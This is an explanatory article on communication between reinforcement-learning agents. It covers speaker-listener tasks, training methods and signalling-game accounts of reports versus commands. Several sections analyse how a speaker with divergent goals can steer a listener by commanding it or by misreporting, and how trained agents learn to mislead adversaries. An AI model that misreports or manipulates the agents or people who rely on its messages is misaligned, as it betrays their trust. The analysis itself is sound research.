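# Can a speaker steer a listener through a communication channel? Reports, commands and control in multi-agent reinforcement learning

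## What are speakers, listeners and channels in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In many of these systems, the agents can also send one another messages over a channel. The messages have no assigned meanings at first, and the agents develop a code during training because a working code earns them more reward. The agent that sends a message is the speaker, and the agent that receives it and acts is the listener. A speaker can help a listener by sharing useful knowledge the listener lacks, and its messages also give it some influence over what the listener does.

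The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning with a single agent. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a number that the designer has attached to outcomes. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action for what the agent observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

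$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the return rises on average. Saying that a speaker "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its training rewards that thing.

When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's policy keeps changing, so the environment seems to change for any one agent, and what that agent learned earlier may no longer hold. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give this as a main reason why methods that work for one agent often fail for two.

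### Who sees what, and when messages travel

The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) defines it for two agents. The model has a set of world states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a set of possible observations. A transition function gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both agents' actions, and an observation function gives the probability of what each agent then observes. The agents share a single reward function. The model also includes an alphabet of messages and a penalty for sending each one. Each agent has one policy for choosing actions and another for choosing messages, and both depend on everything the agent has observed and received so far. In each cycle,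 an agent acts, observes, and then may send a message.

An environment is partially observable when an agent's observation does not reveal the whole state. Facts that the speaker observes and the listener does not are the speaker's privileged information, and they are the reason to have a channel. In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) trained a single central controller on the observations of all the agents, and pointed out that such a controller has no incentive to communicate with itself.

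In current systems, the speaker and the listener are both neural networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, write the message of agent $i$ as $m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i)$, a function of its observation $o_i$ and its internal memory $h_i$. The receiving agent merges the messages it receives into one vector $c$ and draws its action from a policy $\pi(o, c)$, where $o$ is its own observation. Messages are therefore one more input to the listener's network, and training, rather than the architecture, determines how much weight they get relative to the observation.

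The older planning literature assumed more about messages than the learning literature does. Goldman and Zilberstein penalize transmission, and their algorithms, like the analysis in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), assume an exchange after which every agent knows the full state. In effect, the content of a message was fixed in advance as what the sender had observed. Research on learned channels usually drops both assumptions. Messages carry no penalty and affect rewards only through what the listener does, which economists call cheap talk. They also start out meaningless. Cope and McBurney (2024) explain in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* that the environment responds only to physical actions, and no one programs the agents to attach a given symbol to a given fact. With three symbols and three facts, there are six one-to-one codes, all equally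 good as long as both agents use the same one.

### The speaker-listener task

Much of the work on learned channels uses a small test problem that Lowe and colleagues called "cooperative communication". Two agents occupy a flat, simulated world with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the goal for the episode. The speaker sees the goal's colour but cannot move. The listener can move and sees where the landmarks are, but is not shown which one is the goal. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the listener's distance to the correct landmark. In the version that Lin and colleagues describe, the reward is the negative of the squared distance, so it increases as the listener gets closer.

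In the version documented on Farama's *Simple Speaker Listener* page, the speaker chooses among three symbols and the listener among five moves (up, down, left, right, stay). An episode lasts 25 steps by default. The listener observes eleven values: two for its own velocity, six for the relative positions of the landmarks and three for the incoming message. A message sent at one step reaches the listener at the next.

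A person would quickly solve this task by always using the same symbol for each colour. Lowe and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on it for 25,000 episodes, and none solved it. The listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. With one of the algorithms, the speaker repeated the same symbol whatever the goal. If the message carries no information and each landmark is equally likely to be the goal, moving to the middle minimises the listener's expected squared distance from the goal.

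The pair is stuck because each agent needs the other to have learned already. Cope and McBurney put this in a formula. Let $z$ be the fact that only the speaker sees, $m$ its message, $a$ the listener's action, $\pi^l$ the listener's policy and $U(a|z)$ the payoff of the action given the fact. The value to the speaker of sending $m$ is

$$E[U(m|z)] = \sum_{a} \pi^l(a|m)\, U(a|z)$$

The message affects the expected reward only through $\pi^l(a|m)$, the listener's response to it. Before training, that response is random and has the same distribution for every message, so all messages yield the same expected reward and the speaker has no signal to learn from. The listener also has no reason to use the messages, because a random speaker chooses them independently of $z$.

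A simplified case shows how the pair gets out of this situation. Suppose the listener just picks one of the three landmarks, and both agents score 1 if it is the right one. At the start, every message has an expected score of 1/3. Then, by chance, the listener starts to respond to the second symbol by picking the red landmark half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The second symbol's expected score is now 1/2 when red is the goal but only 1/4 when green is, while the other two symbols stay at 1/3. The speaker therefore gradually sends the second symbol more often for red and less often for green. This makes the symbol evidence that red is the goal, so the listener becomes even more likely to pick red in response. These scores are compatible with reading the symbol as either a report ("the goal is red") or a command ("go to red").

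### Two ways to train a channel

Learning from lucky accidents is slow, and it gets slower with longer episodes and more messages. When an episode goes badly, it is also unclear which agent was at fault, because a correct message followed by a wrong move gets the same poor reward as a wrong message. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) presented two methods, and most later work builds on one or the other.

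Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats sending a message as an action. It builds on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the expected return from each available action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A RIAL agent keeps separate estimates for its physical actions and its messages. After the speaker sends a message, training moves the estimate for that message towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next situation. This calculation uses what the speaker observed, which message it sent and what happened next, but it doesn't use the listener's weights. In the speaker's learning, the listener is part of the environment, and the speaker finds out by trial what each message makes the listener do.

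Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) trains the speaker using gradients from the listener. During training, the speaker outputs a continuous number instead of a discrete symbol, and this number feeds directly into the listener's network. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight in a network contributed to an error, carries the error in the listener's estimates of return back through the listener's network and the channel to the speaker's weights. By the chain rule, the speaker's update multiplies how the listener's error changes with the message by how the message changes with the speaker's weights. The speaker thus learns which small change to the message would have reduced the listener's error, without having to try it. After training, DIAL converts each number to a single bit (1 if positive, 0 otherwise) so that the agents can use a discrete channel.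 Noise on the channel during training pushes the numbers towards two well-separated clusters, so little information is lost in the rounding.

In one game, two agents each look at a handwritten digit, exchange one bit per step, and guess each other's digit at the fifth step. DIAL, with one network shared by both agents, learned a binary code for the digits and reached the best achievable score, while RIAL failed to learn. On an easier problem with three agents and a single light switch as the channel, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four agents, RIAL agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents with no channel. Part of DIAL's lead came from sharing a network. Foerster and colleagues found that without sharing, DIAL performed about as well as RIAL on the switch problem.

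Later reviews still use this split. In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) sort later systems into "reinforced" and "differentiable" ones. In the neighbouring field that studies how agents invent languages, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) find the same two approaches in almost all the work they review in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*. One is REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a message more probable when a good return follows it. The other is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax trick, which sends a discrete symbol forward but passes gradients back as though the choice had been smooth.

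Some methods don't fit neatly into either category. Lowe and colleagues solved the speaker-listener task by giving each agent a critic, a second network that estimates the agent's return from both agents' observations and actions. The critics are used only during training. With this method, the listener reached the goal 84.0% of the time. Lin and colleagues instead had their central controller, which sees everything, label the correct move for the listener. They then used backpropagation to adjust the speaker's messages so that the listener's move would match the label, which makes the listener's action the training target for the message.

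### Shared reward and mixed motives

In a Dec-POMDP, the speaker and listener share one reward function, so they gain and lose together. This is called the cooperative or shared-reward setting, and RIAL and DIAL were both developed for it. If each agent $i$ instead has its own reward function $r_i$, the model becomes what Lowe and colleagues call a partially observable Markov game. The game is fully competitive if the rewards are exactly opposed, and mixed-motive if they partly agree and partly conflict.

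The cooperative speaker-listener task becomes one with conflicting rewards if the speaker's reward depends on the listener's distance to a landmark other than the listener's goal. The channel and the split of information stay the same. RIAL runs as before, except that the speaker's estimates now track its own reward. DIAL trains the speaker on the listener's error, so in its original form it would keep training the speaker to serve the listener, whatever the speaker's reward function. A designer who wanted a self-interested speaker would have to send the speaker's own objective back through the listener's network instead. Lowe and colleagues' separate critics handle conflicting rewards without modification.

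Agents learn to mislead when doing so increases their reward. In another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, a team must reach a target landmark while an adversary, which does not know which landmark is the target, tries to reach it too. The team loses reward when the adversary gets close. With two landmarks, the team learned to hide the target by covering both, and did so around 94% of the time. The task had no message channel, so the team misled the adversary through movement alone. Chen and colleagues observe that when agents in competitive and mixed-motive settings can communicate, communication becomes a means of influencing and deceiving as well as cooperating.

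Conflicting interests can also stop agents from communicating. Bailey and colleagues note that communication is less likely to emerge between agents that compete, and Zhu and colleagues describe experiments in which opponents with access to a channel eventually learned to stop sending messages, so that others could not exploit what they revealed. Listeners can also ignore messages, since a listener with its own reward has reason to obey only when doing so increases that reward. The troublesome cases are those in which the agents' interests overlap enough for the listener to keep listening but differ enough for the speaker to gain by misusing the listener's attention.

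In all of these settings, the speaker's return depends on the listener's actions. The speaker is therefore rewarded for steering the listener, which means sending whichever message leads to the action that earns the speaker the most reward. Whether the message is true, or leaves the listener free to use its own observations, matters only to the extent that it changes what the listener does.

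## How does a command differ from a report?

A listener that heads for the red landmark whenever it receives the second symbol may have learned that the symbol means "the goal is red" or that it means "go to red". The philosopher David Lewis encountered the same ambiguity in *Convention* (1969), in a simple game that still serves as a minimal model of communication. Later writers have extended the game so that reports and commands can be distinguished, but they disagree about what makes them different. The answer matters for control because a speaker with its own goals can often achieve more with a command than with a report.

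### Lewis's signalling game

The smallest version, which Chen (2025) describes in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, has two equally likely states of the world, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The speaker sees the state and sends one of two messages, $m_1$ or $m_2$. The listener sees only the message and takes action $\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_2$. Both agents score 1 if the action has the same number as the state, and 0 otherwise. Lewis used the term "signalling system" for a pair of rules, one for each agent, that always leads to the right action. This game has two. In one, the speaker sends $m_1$ in $w_1$ and $m_2$ in $w_2$, and the listener takes $\alpha_1$ after $m_1$ and $\alpha_2$ after $m_2$. In the other, both agents swap the two messages.

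Lewis's own example was the lantern code of the American revolutionary Paul Revere, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) retell in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Revere prepares the matching defence. Two lanterns could mean "they are coming by sea" or "defend the shore", and the code works equally well either way.

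Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, separates two kinds of information in such a message: information about the state that the speaker saw, and information about the action that the listener will take. Each depends on how far the message changes the probabilities. The average over all messages is the mutual information

$$I(m;x) = \sum_{m,x} p(m,x)\, \log_2 \frac{p(x|m)}{p(x)}$$

where $x$ stands for the state or the action. A message that settles the outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a message that leaves the odds unchanged carries none. In a signalling system, each message raises the probability of one state from 1/2 to 1 and does the same for one action, so it carries one bit about each. Skyrms points out that both amounts are just as high if the listener reliably takes the wrong action. They measure how closely messages go with states and actions, whatever the agents score.

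Philosophers call a message that reports indicative and one that commands imperative. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger (2007) concludes that messages in this game refer to pairs of a state and an act, and that the game has too little structure to make them either indicative or imperative. The same overlap appears in economics. In *Directives, Expressives, and Motivation*, Suzuki (2016) models a supervisor who knows which technology suits the situation and a worker who may not. Both want the right choice, and revealing the situation always leads to it, so Suzuki treats the revelation as a directive. His formal definition counts a message as directive if the supervisor sends it in only one state. Most of the philosophers below would call such a message a perfect report.

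### Who deliberates

Lewis suggested distinguishing reports from commands by who has to deliberate. If the listener must deliberate and the speaker need not, the message is a "signal-that", or report. If the speaker must deliberate and the listener must not, it is a "signal-to", or command. If both descriptions fit, Lewis called the signal neutral.

Huttegger turned this suggestion into a game in which the speaker chooses a message and whether to deliberate, and the listener chooses an action and whether to deliberate. In one state, the speaker should deliberate and the listener should act at once, and in the other, only the listener should deliberate. Both agents receive the payoff in the table.

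| State and speaker's choice | Listener deliberates, $\alpha_1$ | Listener does not, $\alpha_1$ | Listener deliberates, $\alpha_2$ | Listener does not, $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$, speaker deliberates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_1$, speaker does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_2$, speaker deliberates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_2$, speaker does not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Chen illustrates the table with an example about predators. In $w_1$ a bird of prey is close, and a listener that stops to think gets caught, so the speaker has to work out the response and the listener has to hide in a bush immediately. In $w_2$ the predator is farther away, so the speaker only reports it and the listener has time to find a tree that is tall and sturdy enough. Each agent has sixteen strategies, since there are four ways to assign deliberation to the two cases and four ways to assign messages or actions. Only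 two combinations of strategies earn the full payoff in both states. In one, $m_1$ is a command to hide and $m_2$ is a report of a distant predator, and the other swaps the two messages.

Huttegger finds this division in animals. When vervet monkeys hear the leopard alarm, they usually run up a tree at once, so the call resembles a command. When they hear the snake alarm, they stand on two legs and look around before deciding what to do, so that call resembles a report. California ground squirrels have two calls that seem to mean "aerial predator" and "ground predator", but they sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far away. These exceptions make sense if squirrels use the aerial call when listeners must respond immediately and the ground call when there is time to look. Among people, a doctor usually tells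 a patient what to do rather than what is wrong, because the patient couldn't work out the treatment from the diagnosis, but someone who is well placed to decide would rather have the information.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected in *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011) that each of Huttegger's messages still corresponds to one state and one action. An observer who knows the code can infer both from either message, as in Lewis's game. Zollman thought a report should specify the state and leave the action open, and a command should do the opposite.

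Michael Franke raised another objection in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012). He argued that a formal model should use the criteria by which linguists tell clause types apart across languages, and linguists in the field do not identify an imperative by checking whether anyone deliberated before speaking. Franke offered two models, one based on what a message denotes and one on its effect in conversation. The second needs norms that evolve together with meanings, because giving a directive changes what the hearer is supposed to do. As Chen notes, Huttegger also meant to cover animal signals, where Franke's objection has less force.

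The deliberation criterion is also difficult to apply to trained agents in practice. For Huttegger, deliberation is any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output such as a decision. A listener's policy network does this at every step, whether it is following an order or working out the consequences of a report. To distinguish the two cases, the criterion would also need a measure of how much processing a message saves.

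### What the message carries information about

In Zollman's own model, the speaker can send different messages to two listeners, who must take different actions. The state determines which listener takes which action. Two kinds of stable arrangement solve the problem, and Zollman calls them assertive and directive. Here is an example of each, with listener 1's entry first.

| State | Right actions | Messages, assertive | Messages, directive |
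|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ | $m_1$, $m_1$ | $m_1$, $m_2$ |
| $w_2$ | $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_1$ | $m_2$, $m_2$ | $m_2$, $m_1$ |

In the assertive arrangement, the speaker broadcasts the state and the listeners respond differently. On receiving $m_1$, listener 1 takes $\alpha_1$ and listener 2 takes $\alpha_2$. The message reveals the state, but across the two listeners, both actions are equally likely. In the directive arrangement, the speaker works out which action each listener should take, and both listeners respond to $m_1$ with $\alpha_1$ and to $m_2$ with $\alpha_2$. The message determines the action but doesn't reveal the state, because the speaker sends $m_1$ to one of the listeners in either state.

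This difference depends on averaging over the listeners. Anyone who knows that a message went to listener 1 can infer both the state $w_1$ and the action $\alpha_1$ from $m_1$ under either code, so the difference disappears. The codes still differ in who uses the listener's role. Under the assertive code, each listener combines the message with its knowledge of which listener it is, while under the directive code, the speaker has already taken the role into account.

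In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) use a signalling game to argue that pain is mostly a command. Injury, overexertion and a hand too close to a flame all cause pain, and much the same response, protecting the body part, suits all of them. The signal therefore carries little information about its cause and a good deal about what to do. In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2009) define a message's indicative meaning as the set of states it indicates and its imperative meaning as the actions it induces. The two can differ when agents are unsure of each other's grasp of the language. A speaker that doesn't know whether the listener can decode a message may know exactly what the message indicates and still be uncertain what the listener will do.

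Some games contain no outside state to report. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish matching an act to a state, as in Lewis's game, from matching one agent's act to another's. In one game of the second kind, one person prefers the ballet and the other prefers football, but each would rather join the other than go out alone. If the ballet-lover speaks first, "I'm going to the ballet" and "come to the ballet" have the same effect. The message carries full information about both people's actions, so measuring the information in bits does not distinguish a report of the speaker's plan from a command to join it. The speaker has also steered the listener to the evening the listener likes less, without saying anything false.

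### Whether the listener's own knowledge still matters

Chen makes two criticisms of Huttegger's and Zollman's models. First, each message is a single unit, so no part of it can mark it as a report or a command, as grammar does in "the door is closed" and "close the door". Second, neither model contains a report and a command that share content, as those two sentences do in both concerning a closed door. In Zollman's game, reports and commands cannot occur together, since every message in an assertive arrangement is a report and every message in a directive one is a command.

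In Chen's own game, the Marked Signaling Game, the listener knows something the speaker doesn't. The state has three components, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and each takes one of two values with equal probability. The speaker sees $A$ and $B$, and the listener sees $C$. A message has two parts: the first is $n_1$ or $n_2$, and the second is $m_1$ or $m_2$. The table gives the action that earns both agents 1, and the other action earns them 0.

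| What the speaker sees | Right action if the listener sees $c_1$ | Right action if the listener sees $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1, b_1$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_1$ |
| $a_1, b_2$ | $\alpha_2$ | $\alpha_2$ |
| $a_2, b_1$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ |
| $a_2, b_2$ | $\alpha_2$ | $\alpha_1$ |

When $A$ is $a_1$, $B$ alone determines the right action. When $A$ is $a_2$, the right action depends on both $B$ and $C$. In one stable code, the speaker uses the first part of the message for $A$ and the second for $B$. A message that begins with $n_1$ gives the listener enough to act on, and Chen calls it imperative. A message that begins with $n_2$ gives the listener the value of $B$, but the listener must also look at $C$, and Chen calls this message indicative. The part $m_1$ means $b_1$ after either marker, so a report and a command now share content.

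Agents do not always learn a code in which each part of the message has a fixed meaning. Of the 24 stable codes that lead to the right action in every state, eight have this property. In the other sixteen, the meaning of at least one part depends on the other part. Chen simulated agents that learned by simple reinforcement. When they reached one of the 24 codes, it was one of these eight about a third of the time, which matches the eight codes' share of the total.

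Chen concedes that, because the marker $n_1$ goes with the state component $a_1$, one could say that it simply means $a_1$ and that every message in the game is a report. Chen replies only that the other interpretation is also reasonable, and that this objection would be less attractive in a version where the listener first decides whether to consult $C$. But even if every message is a report, the listener behaves differently after the two markers. After $n_1$, its action no longer depends on what it sees, which is what matters for control.

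### One task, two codes

A smaller task shows the full difference. The speaker sees a bit $s$ and the listener sees a bit $c$. The bits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The right action is $s$ XOR $c$ (exclusive or), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Chen's game reduces to this task when $A$ is always $a_2$. Zollman's game has the same structure, with the listener's role in place of $c$.

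Under a reporting code, the speaker sends $m = s$ and the listener computes $m$ XOR $c$. If the speaker can also see $c$, the agents can instead use a commanding code, in which the speaker sends $m = s$ XOR $c$ and the listener takes $m$ as its action.

| $s$ | $c$ | Right action | Message as report | Message as command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
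| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With either code, the listener always takes the right action. As a report, the message equals $s$, so $I(m;s) = 1$ bit. The listener copies $c$ after $m = 0$ and does the opposite of $c$ after $m = 1$. Both actions are equally likely after either message, so the message alone carries no information about the action $a$, and $I(m;a) = 0$. As a command, the message equals the action, so $I(m;a) = 1$ bit. A command of 0 can come from $s = 0$ and $c = 0$ or from $s = 1$ and $c = 1$, and a command of 1 can come from the other two cases. Both values of $s$ are equally likely after either command, so $I(m;s) = 0$.

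The difference disappears once $c$ is known. With $c$ fixed, changing the message changes the action under both codes, so $I(m;a|c) = 1$ bit in both. The causal influence of communication, which is how much the listener's action changes when only the message changes, is therefore the same for a report and a command. A listener that sees $c$ can also recover $s$ from a command by computing $m$ XOR $c$, although it does not need $s$ to act.

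These figures depend on what one counts as an action. The report $m = 1$ could also be the instruction "do the opposite of your bit", and $m = 0$ could be "copy your bit". If copying and reversing are the listener's two actions, the report determines which one it takes and is therefore a command. Similarly, in the speaker-listener task with the coloured landmarks, a symbol for red determines the listener's destination, but whether the listener moves up or left depends on where it sees the red landmark. The ambiguity in Lewis's game therefore reappears when actions are described more abstractly, and anyone who calls a message a command has to specify which choice it commands. In the XOR task, the relevant choice is between 0 and 1, and a message is a command if the listener makes that choice without using $c$.

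### When the speaker wants another action

Now suppose the speaker has its own target action $t$, a uniformly random bit independent of $s$ and $c$, and the listener keeps the policy it learned when the two shared a goal.

A listener that obeys commands takes whatever action the message names, so the speaker can always get action $t$ by sending $t$. The speaker does not need to know $s$ or $c$ to do this. It needed to see $c$ only while the agents were learning the code, because otherwise its commands would have been right only half the time and the listener would have had no reason to learn to obey.

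A listener that uses reports takes the action $m$ XOR $c$. To get the action $t$, the speaker has to send $t$ XOR $c$, which it can work out only if it knows $c$. This message differs from $s$ exactly when $t$ is the wrong action for the listener, so the speaker must also be willing to misreport $s$.

| How the listener uses the message | What the speaker knows and does | How often the speaker gets its target |
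|---|---|---|
| Obeys it as a command | Sends $t$ | Always |
| Combines it with $c$ | Knows $c$ and misreports $s$ when necessary | Always |
| Combines it with $c$ | Knows $c$ but always reports $s$ truthfully | Half the time |
| Combines it with $c$ | Does not know $c$ | Half the time, whatever it sends |

Between the extremes, the speaker's control increases with its knowledge of the listener. If the speaker guesses $c$ correctly with probability $q$ and misreports freely, it gets its target with probability $q$. Receiving reports rather than commands therefore protects the listener only as long as the speaker cannot predict what the listener will combine them with.

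Private knowledge keeps a speaker that doesn't know $c$ from choosing the listener's action, but it doesn't keep the speaker from making that action wrong. A speaker that only wants the listener to be wrong can send the opposite of $s$ every time, and the listener's computation then produces the wrong action whatever $c$ is.

In Chen's game, one listener can have both habits. After learning the code with markers, the listener uses $C$ when a message begins with $n_2$ and ignores $C$ when a message begins with $n_1$. A speaker that never sees $C$ can bring about $\alpha_1$ with $n_1 m_1$ and $\alpha_2$ with $n_1 m_2$, even in states where the listener should have used $C$. If the speaker's goals diverged from the listener's, it would do best to mark every message as a command.

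A speaker can misreport only if its messages can be false, and it is not obvious that they can be when the agents invented the code. Suppose speakers send a predator call both when they see a predator and when they want a rival's food. The call could then mean "there is a predator or I want your food", which would never be false. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, avoid this by taking the meaning from the situations in which speaker and listener have a common interest. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, reach a similar result by assigning content according to the states that help to keep the code in use, counting only states in which the message leaves both agents better off than they would be without signals. On either account, the XOR listener's code gets its meaning from the period when the agents had the same goal,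 so a speaker that later sends 1 when $s$ is 0 is misreporting.

Tufted capuchin monkeys do something like this. Skyrms and Barrett describe experiments in which the primatologist Brandon Wheeler put pieces of banana on feeding platforms and recorded the alarm calls that followed. Low-ranking monkeys sometimes gave the urgent call for a ground predator when there was none. Dominant monkeys nearby fled about 40% of the time, and when they did, the caller got more food in about 70% of cases. The caller therefore had some control over its rivals, but far from full control.

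### Is every assertion a way of directing?

Some philosophers deny that reports and commands are fundamentally different. In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), Bertrand Russell wrote that all adult speech is "in intention, in the imperative mood". He argued that, of the many things they know, people assert only those they want their hearers to know, so a plain statement should begin with "know that". He added that people usually speak because they want the hearer to act on what they say. The logician Charles Hamblin wrote in *Imperatives* (1987) that the passage was not Russell's best work.

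In *Directing Thought*, Schiller defends a modified version, on which whatever makes an act an assertion also makes it a directive. Schiller drops Russell's "know that" as a claim about grammar, since declarative sentences do not contain a hidden command. The argument starts from the view that a speaker's intentions determine which kind of speech act they perform. To direct someone is to intend that they do something for practical reasons, which concern their aims. Asserting seems different, because the speaker intends the hearer to take in information, and a belief should respond to evidence alone.

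Schiller then draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who sees an assertion as a proposal to change the common ground, the information that participants in a conversation treat as shared. To take part, the hearer must accept the information for the purposes of the conversation, which is possible without believing it. Schiller takes acceptance to be a readiness to act as though the information is true, and people can have practical reasons for or against that readiness. Schiller concludes that an assertion is an instruction to act as though something is true, and that the transfer of information is a side effect. Schiller counts only what people do for practical reasons as "doing something", because if any mental process counted, every assertion would trivially be a directive. Anyone who thinks the point of an assertion is to produce belief can reject the step from belief to acceptance.

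The philosopher Jessica Keiser makes a related argument that philosophers of language have concentrated on idealised conversations in which everyone cooperates to learn about the world. In her view, the essential function of language is to direct attention to serve varied social and political goals.

Speakers trained on cheap talk earn reward only through the listener's response, so something close to Russell's claim holds for them by construction. But that claim concerns the speaker, and the two codes in the XOR task differ in what the listener must do with them. If the instruction is to act as though $s$ is 1, the listener must combine it with $c$ to determine its action, which is unnecessary if the instruction is to take action 1. A speaker that knows nothing about $c$ can therefore steer the listener with the second instruction but not the first.

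## Why does training turn messages into commands, even among agents with the same goal?

In the XOR task, a reporting code and a commanding code earn the same reward, so a shared goal does not by itself favour either. Which code a pair of agents learns depends on how much the speaker can see, whether the listener can remember, and how much the channel can carry at each step. In many standard test tasks, these conditions make commands easier to learn than reports, or make commands the only code that works.

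### Payment for the listener's actions

The speaker earns reward only through the listener's actions, so even a speaker that fully shares the listener's interests will send an inaccurate message if it leads to a better action. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows this in a model from economics. The speaker, a Q-learning program, sees a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and sends a number from the same range. The listener, which does not learn, knows how the speaker currently behaves and responds with its best estimate $y$ of $x$. Both agents lose $(y-x)^2$. To learn, the speaker must sometimes try random messages. The listener cannot tell when this happens, so it pulls its estimate towards the middle of the range.

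Suppose the speaker sends a random message 10% of the time and is otherwise truthful. The listener's best response to a message $m$ is then $y = 0.9m + 0.05$. If $x$ is 0.05, the truthful message leads to an estimate of 0.095, whereas the message 0 leads to an estimate of 0.05, so both agents do better if the speaker understates $x$.

Calvano and colleagues argue that a fully truthful code is unstable for this reason when the speaker explores enough. In simulations with 21 possible numbers, speakers that started with meaningless messages ended up with 98.0% to 99.5% of the benefit of full information, and those that started out truthful ended up with 98.5% to 99.7%. None reached 100%, because the speakers came to use one message for several numbers near the ends of the range. The result shows that training fits messages to the listener's response, even when this makes them less accurate.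 It doesn't show commands replacing reports, because stating the number and recommending an estimate amount to the same thing in this model.

### Speakers that see the listener's situation

To give a useful command, the speaker usually has to know where the listener is, and experimenters often give it this information. A speaker that sees everything relevant can work out the best action and send it as a command. If the listener has five possible actions, five messages are then enough for it to act perfectly, however many states the world has, and its own observations add nothing.

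*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) makes the speaker-listener task harder in two stages. The easiest version is the familiar one, with three coloured landmarks and three symbols. The next has six identical landmarks and only five symbols, so the speaker can no longer give each landmark its own symbol, but it sees the listener's position and can send directions instead. In the hardest version, the listener observes only its own velocity and the incoming message, and it must also avoid six obstacles. Because this listener doesn't know its own position, even the target's exact coordinates would be of little use to it, and the speaker has to tell it which way to go.

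After training, the researchers fed the listener the same symbol for ten consecutive steps and plotted its path. With the standard method of Lowe and colleagues, different symbols sent the listener in fairly distinct directions. When the researchers added a reward for keeping the listener responsive to the speaker, the directions became sharper and one symbol made the listener wait, which they describe as "nearly perfect control by the speaker". The average distance to the target fell from 0.520 to 0.440, and the collision rate from 0.603 to 0.266. But commands had already emerged without the extra reward, because the listener had almost nothing else to act on, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a listener that could see the landmarks would also have obeyed.

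Whether the speaker can see where the listener is also matters in more realistic settings. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) trained an "oracle" with a map of a building to help a "navigator" that moves through it using a camera. In preliminary runs, the oracle's map did not show the navigator's position, and the pair learned neither the task nor a useful code. The researchers suspect that part of the difficulty was working out the navigator's position from its camera images. In their main experiments, the oracle sees the navigator's position and the direction it is facing.

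### Memory and bandwidth on an 8 by 8 grid

A small example shows how memory and channel size affect the choice of code. A listener on an 8 by 8 grid has to reach a target cell, which is equally likely to be any of the 64. The listener sees its own position but not the target, while the speaker sees both. At each step the listener can move up, down, left or right, or stay still.

Naming the target takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, and the speaker names it only once if the listener can remember it. Naming one of five moves takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, but the speaker has to name one at every step. The table gives the total number of bits sent.

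| Steps | A command at every step | A report sent once, to a listener with memory | A report at every step, to a listener without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 6 | 30 |
| 14 (the longest trip) | 32.5 | 6 | 84 |

If the listener has a memory, the report takes fewer bits in total than the commands once the trip reaches a third step. Two randomly chosen cells are 5.25 moves apart on average, so a typical trip takes about 12 bits of commands. A designer who wanted to minimize the number of bits sent would choose reports.

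If the listener has no memory, though, commands take fewer bits than reports on trips of any length. A listener that acts only on its current observation and the current message loses the report when the next step begins, so the speaker has to repeat it. The repeated report takes 6 bits per step, while a command takes 2.3. Such listeners are common in experiments. For example, the policies that van der Heiden and colleagues trained were plain two-layer networks with no memory.

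Even a listener with memory may do better with commands if the channel is narrow. Suppose the speaker can send one of five symbols at each step. Two symbols distinguish only 25 targets and three distinguish 125, so a report of the target needs three symbols. The listener must remember the first two until the third arrives, and it must have learned what the combinations mean. If it stands still while it waits, it starts two steps late and needs 7.25 steps on average instead of 5.25. A command fits into a single symbol, and the listener can act on it at once. Although reports use fewer bits over the whole trip, these channels limit capacity per step, and commands need less of it.

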